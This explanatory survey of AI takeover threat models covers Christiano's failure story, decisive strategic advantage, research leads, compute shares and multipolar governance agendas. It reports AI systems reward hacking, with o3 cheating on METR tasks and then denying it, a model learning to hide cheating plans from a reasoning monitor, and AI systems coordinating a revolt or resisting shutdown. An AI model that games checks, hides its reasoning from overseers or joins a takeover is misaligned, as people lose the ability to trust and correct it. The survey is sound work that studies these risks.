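Ngo returned to the post a year later for examples and found it vaguer than he remembered. He could not tell whether AI would need to control armies or basic infrastructure before a failure became irrecoverable, or how well the systems would have to cooperate to stop people from dealing with them one at a time. He lowered his estimate of how likely the scenario was.

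### Why powerful systems would risk what they have

Ngo had already raised a more basic objection in 2019. He argued that the AI systems with the most influence also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they have a reason to police one another to prevent one. He compared them to the world's leaders. Humanity might not recover if every leader launched a coup on the same day, but that does not make simultaneous coups likely.

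Dai answered that influential systems might still gain more from a catastrophe than from following the rules. They might expect humans to eventually unite and take away their influence, or hope to seize human property in the confusion. He thought this would not require much coordination, and pointed to China's warlord era, when many military commanders took power for themselves at about the same time. He thought most of today's leaders refrain from coups because they would gain little that they don't already have. Ngo replied that coordination would be difficult among systems as powerful as companies and fairly easy among systems as powerful as countries. He thought that at some point enough systems would probably be able to cause a catastrophe and benefit from it, but he was very unsure.

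Christiano (2023) later gave a fuller answer in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, comparing the situation to a revolt. Suppose an AI system values its present position at 1, a share in a successful takeover at 3, and a failed attempt at 0. It should join a takeover that has more than a one-in-three chance of success. That chance is close to zero if the other systems stay loyal and may be close to one if they all join, so the system's choice depends on what it expects the others to do. A war, or a few early defections that convince the rest that humans are losing control, could therefore move the systems from loyalty to revolt without any change in the systems themselves.

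This answers Ngo's point about incentives, but it also gives some hope. Systems that misjudge the moment will rebel too early and fail, giving the kind of warning that Sotala had expected from rivals who attack early. Christiano worried about how developers would respond. If they train later systems not to repeat the failure, those systems may learn to behave well, or they may learn that a rebellion has to be bigger to succeed. He put the chance of outcomes like these in the tens of percent.

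Several readers recognised the treacherous turn in Part II. Zack Davis described Part II as the classic treacherous turn happening piecemeal in many systems across society. Kokotajlo, who later endorsed Part II, matched its stages to Bostrom's: systems gain influence by doing well on tests, then their incentives change, and leaders find that nobody obeys them.

### Who controls the armies

Carl Shulman thought Christiano's wording hid how the story ends. He complained that it led readers to believe robot armies would not seize the world, when by then any effective army would be robotic and controlled by AI systems in conflict with humanity.

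His evidence was Dylan Matthews's article about the post for the news site Vox. Matthews took "influence" to mean influence over people, the kind a company founder needs with investors. He described a breakdown of society after which persuasive machines continue to give advice that some people follow. Christiano, who regarded control of the military as a central example of influence, agreed that Matthews had misunderstood and that his own choice of word had probably encouraged the mistake. He still preferred "influence" to "power", because "power" tends to start arguments about what power is. He also corrected the article's suggestion that influence-seeking AI is a problem because it does its assigned job worse. The problem, in his view, is that such systems will eventually come into conflict with people and may be much more capable than people are.

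Shulman wanted Christiano to state that even a united humanity would eventually be unable to fight back. Christiano replied that failure would probably come earlier, because a divided humanity is easier to defeat. He added that describing the defeat of a united humanity might make unity look like a solution when it only buys time. It hardly mattered to him whether there was a literal robot army. Shulman answered that AI would end up controlling the means of force either way, and that readers needed to know this as well as how people got into the situation. Christiano conceded that he had miscommunicated the ending and that "lots of obvious destruction" had been an understatement.

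Christiano agreed that robot armies are an important part of Part II, but he did not expect them to be a short-term danger in Part I. He thought developers could probably train AI to avoid killing people, for example by having it choose actions whose results people would find acceptable on video. The videos would still look fine when things had gone badly wrong, because the problems would be too complicated for people to understand. Shulman pointed out that Christiano himself had earlier warned that an AI might tamper with the cameras. Christiano replied that he was describing the most likely failures. He expected people to succeed more often than not, so he thought these failures would be near misses, in which developers had prevented crude tricks like hacked cameras for a long time.

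Even so, he expected a robot takeover soon after the events of Part I, perhaps within about a year. He admitted that Part I was misleading about this, especially its last sentence, which describes humanity spreading through the stars with human values as one weak force among many. He wrote that if machines have enclosed the sun to collect its energy by 2050, perhaps nobody will care what happened in 2048 and 2049. He focused on those years because they were the last in which people could have prevented the outcome. He also thought stories about killer robots make alignment look too easy, because teaching an AI not to kill is not the difficult part of giving it a good objective.

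Shulman doubted that the intermediate stage would last. He expected that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the damage, while people who could no longer do this would lose nearly everything. He could also imagine AI systems having taken over the United States and China, including their robot armies, while Japan's AI and army still obeyed the Japanese. Vanessa Kosoy pictured a takeover mostly by persuasion, in which humans do most of the fighting against other humans.

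Christiano and Shulman therefore agreed that at the end of Part II, AI systems jointly control more force than people can overcome, and people cannot take it back. No single system wins suddenly, and none has to be stronger than all the others. In his 2023 talk, Christiano said that even in his optimistic scenarios, AI systems would become able to take over if they acted together, and people would be safe only because the systems would not want to.

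### A single winner through mergers

Dai proposed another scenario, in which a single AI again takes over. Large human organisations put a lot of effort into coordinating their members. AI systems might avoid this by merging their goals and becoming copies of one another, so an economy run by AI could benefit from being much bigger. Some countries might forbid AI-run companies to merge. Others would allow it to compete, until one AI controlled a whole national economy, gained a decisive advantage over the rest of humanity and turned against it.

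Christiano thought mergers between AI systems would aggravate the risks he had described without changing the broad outline. But they make a large difference to who holds the advantage, because one system ends up with a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) in Bostrom's sense, through mergers instead of a sudden jump in capability. Dai also worried that readers would remember one vivid story and forget the other dangers. Christiano had wanted a story close to business as usual, to show people who doubted a fast takeoff or a war that there was still a risk without them.

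### Whether bad targets alone could cost people control for good

A society that pursues the wrong numbers for thirty years and then stops has not suffered a permanent catastrophe. So although a police force can pursue the wrong numbers without anyone being defeated, Part I might still require some advantage to make the catastrophe permanent. Clarke therefore asked what could make the situation irreversible, and found five mechanisms.

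Competition could keep people using harmful AI systems. A police chief who gives up a biased prediction program may see reported crime rise and lose his job, even if everyone would be better off without such programs. (Shah questioned the example, since a biased program that reduces crime might be better than biased officers who don't. Clarke accepted this, but added that using the program could entrench it.) People who profit from the systems would also lobby against regulation, as Facebook did in 2019, when it spent $17 million lobbying the US government. Others could honestly disagree about whether anything is wrong, because the visible figures would all be improving.

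Society may also come to depend on the machines. Clarke asked what would happen if research showed that electricity would eventually make humanity's future worse. He expected people to modify the grid and attack the research, but not to give up electricity. If AI did most of the work of doctors and lawyers, medical and law schools would close, and few people would have the skills to take over again. Finally, the AI systems might resist being shut down. Shutting down the police system would make residents feel less safe, which its training has taught it to prevent.

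How far it could go depends on the kind of AI. Clarke thought a service of Drexler's type, which tries to minimise complaints before the end of each day, would not run a long campaign to convince the public that complaining is useless, but might still give better protection to people who don't complain. A more general system could divide its opponents or cut off funding for research into better AI. Kosoy expected companies and armies to build the more general kind because long-term planning is so profitable.

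Clarke's closest historical precedent was the colonisation of New Zealand. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there. They sold land for guns and metal tools. Each tribe had good reason to sell, because tribes without guns suffered devastating losses in the Musket Wars. Around 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing that it would bring more settlers. In 1848 the British bought over 30% of the country for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. Once the British were well established, they broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war.

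The early stages fit Part I well, but the Māori could not reverse their losses because they faced an opponent with superior force. Shah likewise thought that dependency and resistance were the main reasons to expect a permanent loss. Competition, lobbying and disagreement can delay a correction for decades, but people who still held power could make it at any time. Dependency is a more serious obstacle. Early farmers could not return to hunting without starving much of their enlarged population, even with no enemy forcing them to farm. But people who depend on AI can replace a bad system with a better one, provided they can tell which is better and the bad one does not stop them.

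Christiano later took a similar view in a remark that a commenter added under the post. He counted the catastrophic versions of Part I as a kind of misaligned power-seeking, and thought that power-seeking was the main way the problem would become permanent. The original post already suggested this, since it describes millions of AI systems, each with a simple goal, collectively opposing any large attempt at repair. So the failure in Part I could do harm, or leave people confused about where society is going, without any decisive advantage. Making the loss permanent would probably require one, which AI systems would again hold jointly, even if none of them ever planned a takeover.

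Clarke left open how bad the permanent version would be. The outcomes he considered ranged from slow extinction to a world better than today's in which people have some influence but use only a small part of the universe's resources. He thought Christiano had something close to the better end in mind. Donald Hobson, commenting on Clarke's post, expected something far worse, because a very capable system that pushes almost any simple measure to its limit would have no use for humans as they are.

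### Models that cheat on their tests

In his 2023 talk, Christiano described ways an AI could corrupt the measurements that determine its reward, from flattering its human judges to writing false logs and compromising servers. If the problem was real, he expected researchers to get clear experimental evidence of it in advance. They have since found many examples of the milder forms. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in "Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking" that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks. Asked to speed up a program, it found the answer the scoring software had already calculated and submitted it. On a larger set of tasks it cheated less than 1% of the time, probably in part because it could not see how METR would score them. After one case of cheating, METR asked o3 ten times whether it had done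 what the user wanted, and it answered no every time.

Correction can also go wrong, as Christiano had feared. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model in training whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on coding tasks. When they trained too heavily with this penalty, the model learned to keep such plans out of its reasoning and went on cheating.

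These results support the early steps of Part I, in which machines exploit a measure and a clumsy fix makes the exploitation harder to see. They are much weaker evidence that a whole society could lose control, because METR and OpenAI knew what they wanted the models to do and could check whether they had done it, and OpenAI could still retrain or withdraw a model that cheated.

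## 2019 to 2021: Whether one project could still win under gradual progress

Christiano's failure story ends with many AI systems in power. Kokotajlo kept hearing people argue that gradual progress ruled out a single winner, because no project could innovate faster than the rest of the world combined, rivals would always be close behind, and the weaker projects would unite against a front-runner. He disagreed in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He accepted Christiano's expectation that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, but still gave at least a 30% chance that one project, or one AI, would become able to gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). In January 2021 he published a review of his own post, explaining that one of the main steps in its argument was wrong.

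He thought an unaligned AI inside the leading project might conquer the world, but he was not predicting that a group of people would. People who had aligned their AI might instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised projects.

### A shorter lead in a faster world

Kokotajlo began with military history, claiming that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the entire world of thirty years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. No country ever got thirty years ahead of all its contemporaries, and the great powers kept one another in check, but he concluded that such a lead would have been enough to conquer the world.

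If progress is *s* times as fast as it was during the Industrial Revolution, a lead of 30/*s* years should be worth as much as a thirty-year lead was then. That is three years if progress is ten times as fast, and less than four months if it is a hundred times as fast. Leads of that size are fairly common in technology.

One commenter doubted the history, arguing that the Germany of 1939, transported to 1910, would have run out of fuel and munitions before it finished conquering Europe. A more serious objection was that the thirty-year figure is based on countries, which already make up a sizeable part of the world. A project that spends $1 billion a year is about one 100,000th of the world economy and would have to double about seventeen times to match it. Kokotajlo answered that income is a poor guide to who can take over, since Hernán Cortés had a similarly tiny share of Mexico's resources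 when he landed, yet ruled the country three years later. The Cortés example shows that a small group can sometimes win, but not that a thirty-year lead is usually enough for a small group to do so.

### Keeping ideas private

Kokotajlo used a simple model to show how a project could stay ahead without innovating faster than everyone else combined. Each project either publishes the ideas it discovers or keeps them private, and it can use all the public ideas plus its own private ones. Suppose the world publishes a hundred ideas a year, while the leading project keeps twelve private and its closest rival keeps ten. The leader gains two ideas a year on its rival, although it produces only a small part of the total.

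Hoarding ideas works only if they stay private. Kokotajlo did not expect leaks and spying to speed up as much as research, because people in ordinary companies and governments would still do the leaking. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer to build a bomb. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but it had to guard an entire economy for decades, while an AI company would have to guard one organisation for a few years.

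Kokotajlo also thought a project could afford not to sell its best technology. DeepMind was losing roughly a billion dollars a year at the time, and its parent company covered the losses. In his scenario, the leading AI companies "go quiet" early in the takeoff and live on investment or government money. Leaks and sales cut the first company's lead over the second from a year to six months, but by then progress is so fast that six months may be enough. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. At 10 to 100 times the industrial speed, they would equal only 5 to 50 years, and the lower half of that range falls short of the 30 years he required.

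Christiano objected on economic grounds that a company that refuses to sell its technology should fall behind, because a company that sells can spend the income on more research. In a booming economy, investors who could afford to support a secretive project one year might be relatively poor the next. Wei Dai suggested that a project could get around this by selling the use of its technology without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. Kokotajlo came to accept much of Christiano's point, but added that a government could tax the whole booming economy to pay for a secret project.

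Kokotajlo thought rivals would find it harder to share AI research than to organise a trade embargo, because AI research depends more on a few talented people talking face to face. He also argued that a successful coalition of rivals would just be another project, so one project would still have won. This stretches the word "project", because if most of the world joined the coalition, its victory would not be the kind Bostrom feared, unless only a few people controlled it, as Kokotajlo expected.

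### Leads in ideas and leads in time

In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Kokotajlo explained that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a project has thirty private ideas that its rivals lack. If the rivals gain ten ideas a year, the project is three years ahead. If public progress then speeds up until they gain a hundred a year, the lead shrinks to 0.3 years, even if the project keeps all thirty ideas secret. To stay three years ahead, it would need 300.

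He compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a motorway, with the second three seconds behind the first. If each project uses only its own ideas, the distance between the cars grows, but the second still passes every point three seconds after the first. Public research is like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the distance grows only a little while both cars speed up a lot, so the gap in seconds shrinks. If the leader went from 30 ideas ahead to 42 while its rivals' pace rose from 10 ideas a year to 100, its lead would fall from three years to five months.

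Kokotajlo concluded that a project contributing only a small part of the world's progress would find it very hard to keep a three-year lead throughout a takeoff, almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century. None of the original post's critics had noticed the mistake. One thought it did not affect the main claim, since a decisive strategic advantage was still possible. Kokotajlo replied that his argument now supported nearly the opposite conclusion, at least if many projects shared in the progress.

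A growing gap in capability gives the leader a decisive advantage only if it becomes large enough to use before the follower reaches the same level. The distance between Kokotajlo's cars also grows, but the second car still arrives three seconds after the first. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2026) describes a "dominance doctrine" that repeats the confusion. Its holders expect the first developer of superintelligence to overpower everyone else. They believe that once AI can do AI research, any gap between the leader and the rest can only grow, so even a small lead becomes insurmountable.

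Another reader asked whether the ability to win might depend on the lead in ideas after all. Kokotajlo said it might, and called his own model "a bit janky". His figures fit this suggestion. If the industrial world found ten ideas a year, a thirty-year lead was 300 ideas, the same as a three-year lead at a hundred ideas a year or a 0.3-year lead at a thousand.

If a lead of 300 ideas is enough at any speed of progress, a project that is thirty ideas ahead has a tenth of what it needs. Suppose the world finds a hundred ideas a year and everyone except the leader publishes. If the leader finds thirty of them, its lead grows by thirty a year and reaches 300 in nine years. If the world finds a thousand a year and the leader's share stays the same, this takes about eleven months. A leader that finds only three in every hundred would need ninety years at the slower pace and nine at the faster one.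 Acceleration therefore doesn't shrink a lead measured in ideas, but a project with a small share of the research will probably still run out of time. In practice the lead would grow more slowly than these figures suggest, because rivals would rediscover some of the leader's private ideas.

### Who could still win

Kokotajlo still thought that faster progress shortens the lead a winner needs. He also thought a decisive strategic advantage was probably more likely than in earlier periods of rapid growth, since leaks and spying would not speed up as much as AI. He was less sure that this would make up for leads automatically shrinking.

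To his surprise, Christiano had agreed that a major state could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this could take less and less time as progress accelerated. Christiano doubted that a company could do the same. To have more computing power than everyone else combined, a project would need a large fraction of the world's spending, and he thought anything that size would be a coalition of states.

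Kokotajlo thought they might have been talking past each other. He imagined a company gaining control of the American government through AI-improved lobbying and activism, and perhaps some dirty tricks, rather than by fighting the American army. He usually also assumed that the company's own AI systems had already taken control of the company. In that case the state would have the DSA, but the AI would control the state through the company. An outsider would see only a powerful country with an unusually influential AI industry.

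He also thought a company could win if it did a large enough share of the strategically relevant research. He guessed that about 30% at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough. He did not derive this figure, but it is roughly the share at which the leader starts to have the advantage in the idea-counting example.

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson considered whether a country could win through economic growth alone. If advanced AI makes bigger economies grow faster, a country or trading bloc with more than half of world output could eventually leave the others far behind, provided it stopped them from copying its technology. Davidson thought this would take a large, well-coordinated effort. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. He considered it unlikely, though plausible,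 that one company could do the same, because it might have to double its machinery every month for nine months, from $1 trillion worth to more than $400 trillion. In the comments, Kokotajlo argued that people would still copy products at human speed, so a six-month lead at a hundred times the normal pace would be worth fifty years. Davidson answered that the followers would have AI to help them copy.

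### Points of no return

By the time of his review, Kokotajlo had become less interested in who could take over the world than in when it would be too late to prevent a takeover. His *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020) gives examples in which this point of no return passes while humans still appear to be in charge.

In one of Kokotajlo's examples, a laboratory has a superhuman AI that is still confined. Nobody knows how to align it, and other developers will soon build their own. There is too little time to persuade them of the danger, and the only defence against their AI would be another unaligned one. Even if the AI then takes years to conquer the world, the outcome was settled while it was still in the laboratory. In another, fairly weak AI systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that no government can slow their development or keep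 them out of positions of power. In a third, AI that is good at little except persuasion makes politics so tribal that nobody can get governments or AI companies to take the risk seriously.

No one has a decisive strategic advantage in the last two cases, at least not yet. But as in Part I of Christiano's failure story, something must later make the loss permanent. The idea of a point of no return therefore separates the moment when people lose their chance from the moment when somebody else wins, but it doesn't show that people can lose their chance for good when nobody wins.

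It is also hard to identify, even in hindsight, because it depends on what people could have done. One critic objected that influence over the future usually declines gradually, so any single date is only an approximation. Kokotajlo had allowed for this, and even for the possibility that the decline had begun years earlier. A reader of the review proposed control of more than half of the world economy as an upper limit on the advantage required, since an AI with that much could probably win by military force alone, without exceptional skill at persuasion. Nobody had a good lower limit. Kokotajlo suggested listing the skills that might be enough for a takeover and finding a way to measure each.

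By then he considered a joint coup by powerful AI systems, much as in Part II of Christiano's story, the most plausible catastrophe.

### How far ahead the leading developers are

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of AI capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. As of mid-2026, the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, had lasted a little over three months. These figures are for individual models, so a developer that replaced its own best model would have stayed ahead for longer. Still, a three-month lead is slightly below the bottom of Kokotajlo's range. It would match a thirty-year lead in the industrial era only if progress were about 120 times as fast as it was then.

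The gap between countries is larger. Epoch AI found that American developers had built every leading model since 2023 and that Chinese models had trailed them by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. Many of the best Chinese models are *open-weight*, so anyone can download and run them. Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones from January to May 2026. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reported that it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. The lag is longer in hacking, which matters more for a decisive advantage. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated the hacking lag at six to seven months.

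Copying has been faster than Kokotajlo's example of the Soviet bomb would suggest. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how several laboratories built reasoning models within months of o1, some with much less computing power. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Competitors can also train their models on a better model's answers, as Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing with Claude. Because these answers help competitors, Dai's idea of selling a service while keeping the method secret works less well for AI than for a search engine. But Epoch AI doubts that all this copying could make up for having a tenth of the leader's computing power.

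Going without customers has also become much harder. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At an annual rate, that is about forty times DeepMind's old losses. Axios reported in *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) that OpenAI's finance chief had privately questioned whether the company could pay for its future computing contracts unless revenue grew faster. This supports Christiano's view that a company that stopped selling would fall behind, although a government could still pay for a secret project.

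But these comparisons leave out almost all of the leading developers' stronger unreleased models. The real gap between two companies matches the public one if each holds back six months of work, but is six months longer if only the leader does. From the outside, a company that had gone quiet in the way Kokotajlo imagined would look much like one that had stopped making progress. His more recent proposal would make such secrecy harder. As Rodriguez and Cox summarised it for the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026, he wants about a decade of slower and more transparent AI development, partly to keep a few people from gaining unprecedented power.

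### Whether any company has 30% of the research

Nobody publishes each company's share of strategically relevant research. Computing power is a rough substitute, because developers need it to test new ideas. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five large American developers were using at the end of 2025, in units equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. The table's last column uses a world total of about 16 million such units in operation, from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

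| Developer | H100 equivalents | Share of the five | Share of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 26% | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19% | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16% | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10% | 4% |

OpenAI had far less than 30% of the world total but close to 30% of the total for the five. The second comparison may be fairer, since many of the world's AI chips do unrelated work such as choosing advertisements. But OpenAI used only about half of its computing power for research and training, and Google DeepMind had nearly as much in total. If both companies kept their discoveries private in proportion to these shares, OpenAI would gain only about three ideas in every hundred on its nearest rival. At that rate, the leader in the earlier example needed ninety years, or nine at the faster pace. The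 estimates are also uncertain enough that Google DeepMind may have been ahead.

Shares of the world's AI computing power could change quickly. Epoch AI calculated that if OpenAI and Anthropic together had a fifth of it and quadrupled their amount every year while the world total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. But two companies would split that share, and the smaller one, Anthropic, has been catching up because its spending on computing has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

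Both also rent most of their chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic rents from Google and SpaceX, which develop competing models. A company in this position would find it hard to turn a technical lead into power over everyone else without the chip owners' consent, unless its AI could gain control of the hardware another way.

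Automated research could matter more than any of these shares. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's researchers had recently been doubling their use of coding agents about once a month. A developer with more chips and better unreleased models can run more of these agents, and could pull further ahead even if its share of the world's chips stayed the same. If most progress came to depend on private models improving private research, the wind in Kokotajlo's comparison would drop and each car would rely on its own engine. The leader could then stay a few months ahead while the lead it needed to win became shorter.

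## 2018 to 2020: Research agendas for many AI systems with many owners

Kokotajlo and Christiano disagreed about how large a lead one developer would need. In *AI Governance* (2018), the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who directed the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, had already asked how much the size of the lead matters. It was one of many questions that he thought scholars were neglecting. His list was one of several research agendas from 2018 to 2020 about a world with many AI systems and many owners. Their common problem was what could still go wrong in such a world if every system did what its owner wanted.

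### Planning for several kinds of future

Dafoe used "AI governance" for the study of the institutions and circumstances in which people build and use advanced AI, rather than the technical problem of building it safely. He divided the field into three parts and compared them to planning a new city. Studying the technical landscape is like learning the price and strength of steel, studying AI politics is like learning what developers, residents and businesses want and how they might get in each other's way, and studying ideal governance is like drawing up a master plan.

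Allan Dafoe's "AI Governance: A Research Agenda" (2018) lists four sources of catastrophe. AI could make totalitarian governments very hard to overthrow, through surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons. It could lead a great power to start a preventive war, or speed up a crisis until nobody could manage it. Developers could build superhuman systems with the wrong values, which is the only one of the four risks that requires misaligned AI. Finally, competition could erode people's values, because each actor repeatedly has to choose between its values and keeping up with the others.

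Dafoe still considered a single winner possible in this agenda. In his opening scenario, one leading laboratory expects to reach superhuman ability in strategic fields within 6 to 24 months, and he referred readers to Bostrom's chapters on both decisive advantage and multipolar outcomes. The first technical question on his list was whether progress might be sudden and broad. If most of the important abilities arrived at once, there would be little point in studying the order in which they appeared.

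By 2020 Dafoe had distinguished three perspectives on advanced AI. In the first, one or a few superintelligent agents far surpass everybody else. In the second, AI is an "ecology" of agents, services and automated companies, as in Drexler's model. In the third, AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and it could upset nuclear deterrence or the labour market even if it is not especially intelligent. He associated the first perspective with a machine that has a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), and thought that people who expected such a machine soon should concentrate on the few groups most likely to build it. Under the other two, danger could arise in many more scenarios, and reducing it would require many more kinds of expert.

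Dafoe guessed that about 80% of the value of work on AI governance came from something other than its answers, mainly from having competent people whom decision-makers trust. He cited the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control in 1945 and 1946. H. G. Wells had imagined atomic bombs in 1913, but the negotiations depended on espionage, the details of uranium supply and the personalities of a few officials. Dafoe thought any plan for controlling AI written years in advance would almost certainly fail, but the people who had tried to write one would be better prepared.

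One critic doubted that competition reduces safety, since car buyers will pay extra for a safe car. The critic thought competition reduces safety too much only when an unsafe product harms third parties. Dafoe replied that he meant safety beyond what helps a firm win, and that people in a close contest will accept more risk even to themselves. The two did not disagree about AI, because most victims of an AI catastrophe would be third parties.

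### Harm without a malfunction or a villain

In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Zwetsloot and Dafoe observed that analysts usually sort AI risks into accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, in which a person uses it unethically. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm. They added a third, *structural risk*, for cases in which a technology changes people's situation so that even the competent and well-meaning face pressure to make dangerous choices.

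Zwetsloot and Dafoe's clearest example is nuclear deterrence. In their scenario, two countries each rely on missile submarines the other cannot find. To protect their own coasts, both buy AI that combines data from thousands of sensors, and it works so well that each can track the other's submarines. In the next crisis, each government knows it could lose its deterrent within hours, so it is under pressure to escalate first. War could follow even though the software worked as intended and neither government wanted to fight, and the war might not involve any AI. Replacing one decision-maker would hardly reduce the risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared the situation to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which event set it off. They left open how plausible the scenario is.

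Nobody conquers the world in this example, but each government fears that the other is about to gain a decisive advantage.

The three categories overlap. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in an accident caused partly by pressures on its engineers. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive car would look bad beside its competitors, at a time when Uber's new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

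### Two loyal systems and a bad bargain

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a research agenda by Jesse Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk, dealt mainly with conflict between powerful AI systems. It covered war, extortion and other failures of cooperation, whether between AI systems or between people who rely on them. Clifton expected AI to change bargaining because machines might be able to bind themselves to a promise or threat, rewrite themselves, and predict one another much better than people can. Failed bargains could also cause greater losses as the parties became more powerful.

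Clifton started with a question from political science about why rational opponents fight when war harms them both. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100 to each. The first would win a war 60% of the time, and each side would lose 20 by fighting. War is then worth 60 − 20 = 40 to the first country and 40 − 20 = 20 to the second. If they instead let a simulator they both trust pick the winner with the same odds, their prospects are worth 60 and 40. So they have no good reason to fight just because the territory can't be divided. The two remaining reasons are that the countries may be unable to trust each other to honour the result, and that each may have private information about its strength and a motive to exaggerate.

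The ability to make binding threats can create a new problem that Clifton, following Kokotajlo, called a commitment race. Suppose two countries share a fishing ground, and each has an AI negotiator that can lock in a total trade embargo starting at midnight unless the other country gives up its share. Clifton's payoffs for the game of Chicken fit this case. In each cell, the first number is country A's payoff and the second is country B's.

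| | B holds back | B commits to the threat |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| A commits to the threat | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

A's system calculates that if it commits first and B's system sees this, B will give way, because losing 1 is better than losing 10. B's system reasons the same way about A. Both make their threats irrevocable in the same second, before either announcement arrives. Neither can back down, because a threat it could withdraw would not have been credible. The embargo begins at midnight and each country loses 10, though both would have preferred any other outcome in the table. Neither system misunderstood its owner or pursued an aim of its own.

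More cautious systems would allow for the chance that the other system commits. If that chance is q, holding back is worth −q on average and committing is worth 1 − 11q, so the two are equal when q is 10%. If both systems commit 10% of the time, they collide in 1% of disputes, but the chance of at least one collision in a hundred independent disputes is about 63%.

Clifton suggested a more careful kind of commitment, in which a system carries out its threat only if the other side refuses a particular division of the prize. If both systems calculate the fair division by the same method, they will propose the same one and no embargo starts. He admitted that the scheme was brittle, because if one system calculates that its country deserves 60% of the fish and the other calculates 50% for its own, the claims total 110% and both systems carry out their threats. A longer procedure with offers and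 counter-offers would be more robust.

Clifton's agenda also allowed for the possibility that a single actor would come to dominate. He called a unipolar outcome "prima facie preferable" for avoiding conflict, because a dominant actor has nobody left to fight, but warned that research on the balance of power between states complicates this. He thought that having several powers brings a danger of its own, even if all of them have reasonable goals.

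### Cooperation as a subject for AI research

Machine-learning researchers had mostly trained their systems to win at games like chess, Go and two-player poker, where one player's gain is the other's loss and neither has a reason to cooperate. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) measured this focus by counting citations. Around 10% to 15% of machine-learning papers' references to multi-agent research concerned games of pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics. Such games are rare among possible games, and probably in real life too.

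They distinguished alignment, which is "vertical" coordination between a person and the machine that serves them, from cooperation, which is "horizontal" coordination between two or more parties whose wishes all count. Solving the vertical problem gives each owner a machine that shares their interests, but the owners' interests may still conflict.

Better understanding and communication can prevent failures of cooperation that result from ignorance, but other failures happen even when everyone is fully informed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. Talking does not help, but if one player can bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other's best choice is to cooperate too. Similarly, some American states have promised to give their presidential electoral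 votes to the winner of the national popular vote once enough other states make the same promise. Commitment made the fishing dispute worse, but it can also solve a dilemma, depending on what the parties commit to.

Dafoe and his co-authors acknowledged that skill at cooperation also helps price-fixers and criminals, and that understanding an opponent is as useful for extortion as for compromise. They still thought that large and widely shared improvements in cooperative skill would usually do good, partly because improvements in coercion tend to cancel out between equals while improvements in cooperation add up. But if one alliance learned to cooperate much better than everybody else, it might come to dominate the rest, and they noted that greater cohesion in one country can endanger its rivals. Otherwise they assumed that several parties would remain, so of these agendas, theirs least allows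 for the possibility of a single winner.

### One human and one machine, or many of each

In their 2020 paper *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Andrew Critch of the University of California, Berkeley, and David Krueger of the University of Montreal made the most detailed case for studying many systems and many owners together. They described the use of AI as delegation and sorted it by how many people delegate and how many systems they delegate to. They counted an institution as one person if it was well enough organised. The examples in the table are invented.

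| Case | Who delegates to what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single/single | One human to one AI system | A doctor uses a program that reads scans |
| Single/multi | One human to several AI systems | A shipping firm runs a fleet of robot lorries |
| Multi/single | Several humans to one AI system | Five countries share a system that manages their river |
| Multi/multi | Several humans to several AI systems | Rival banks' trading programs meet in one market |

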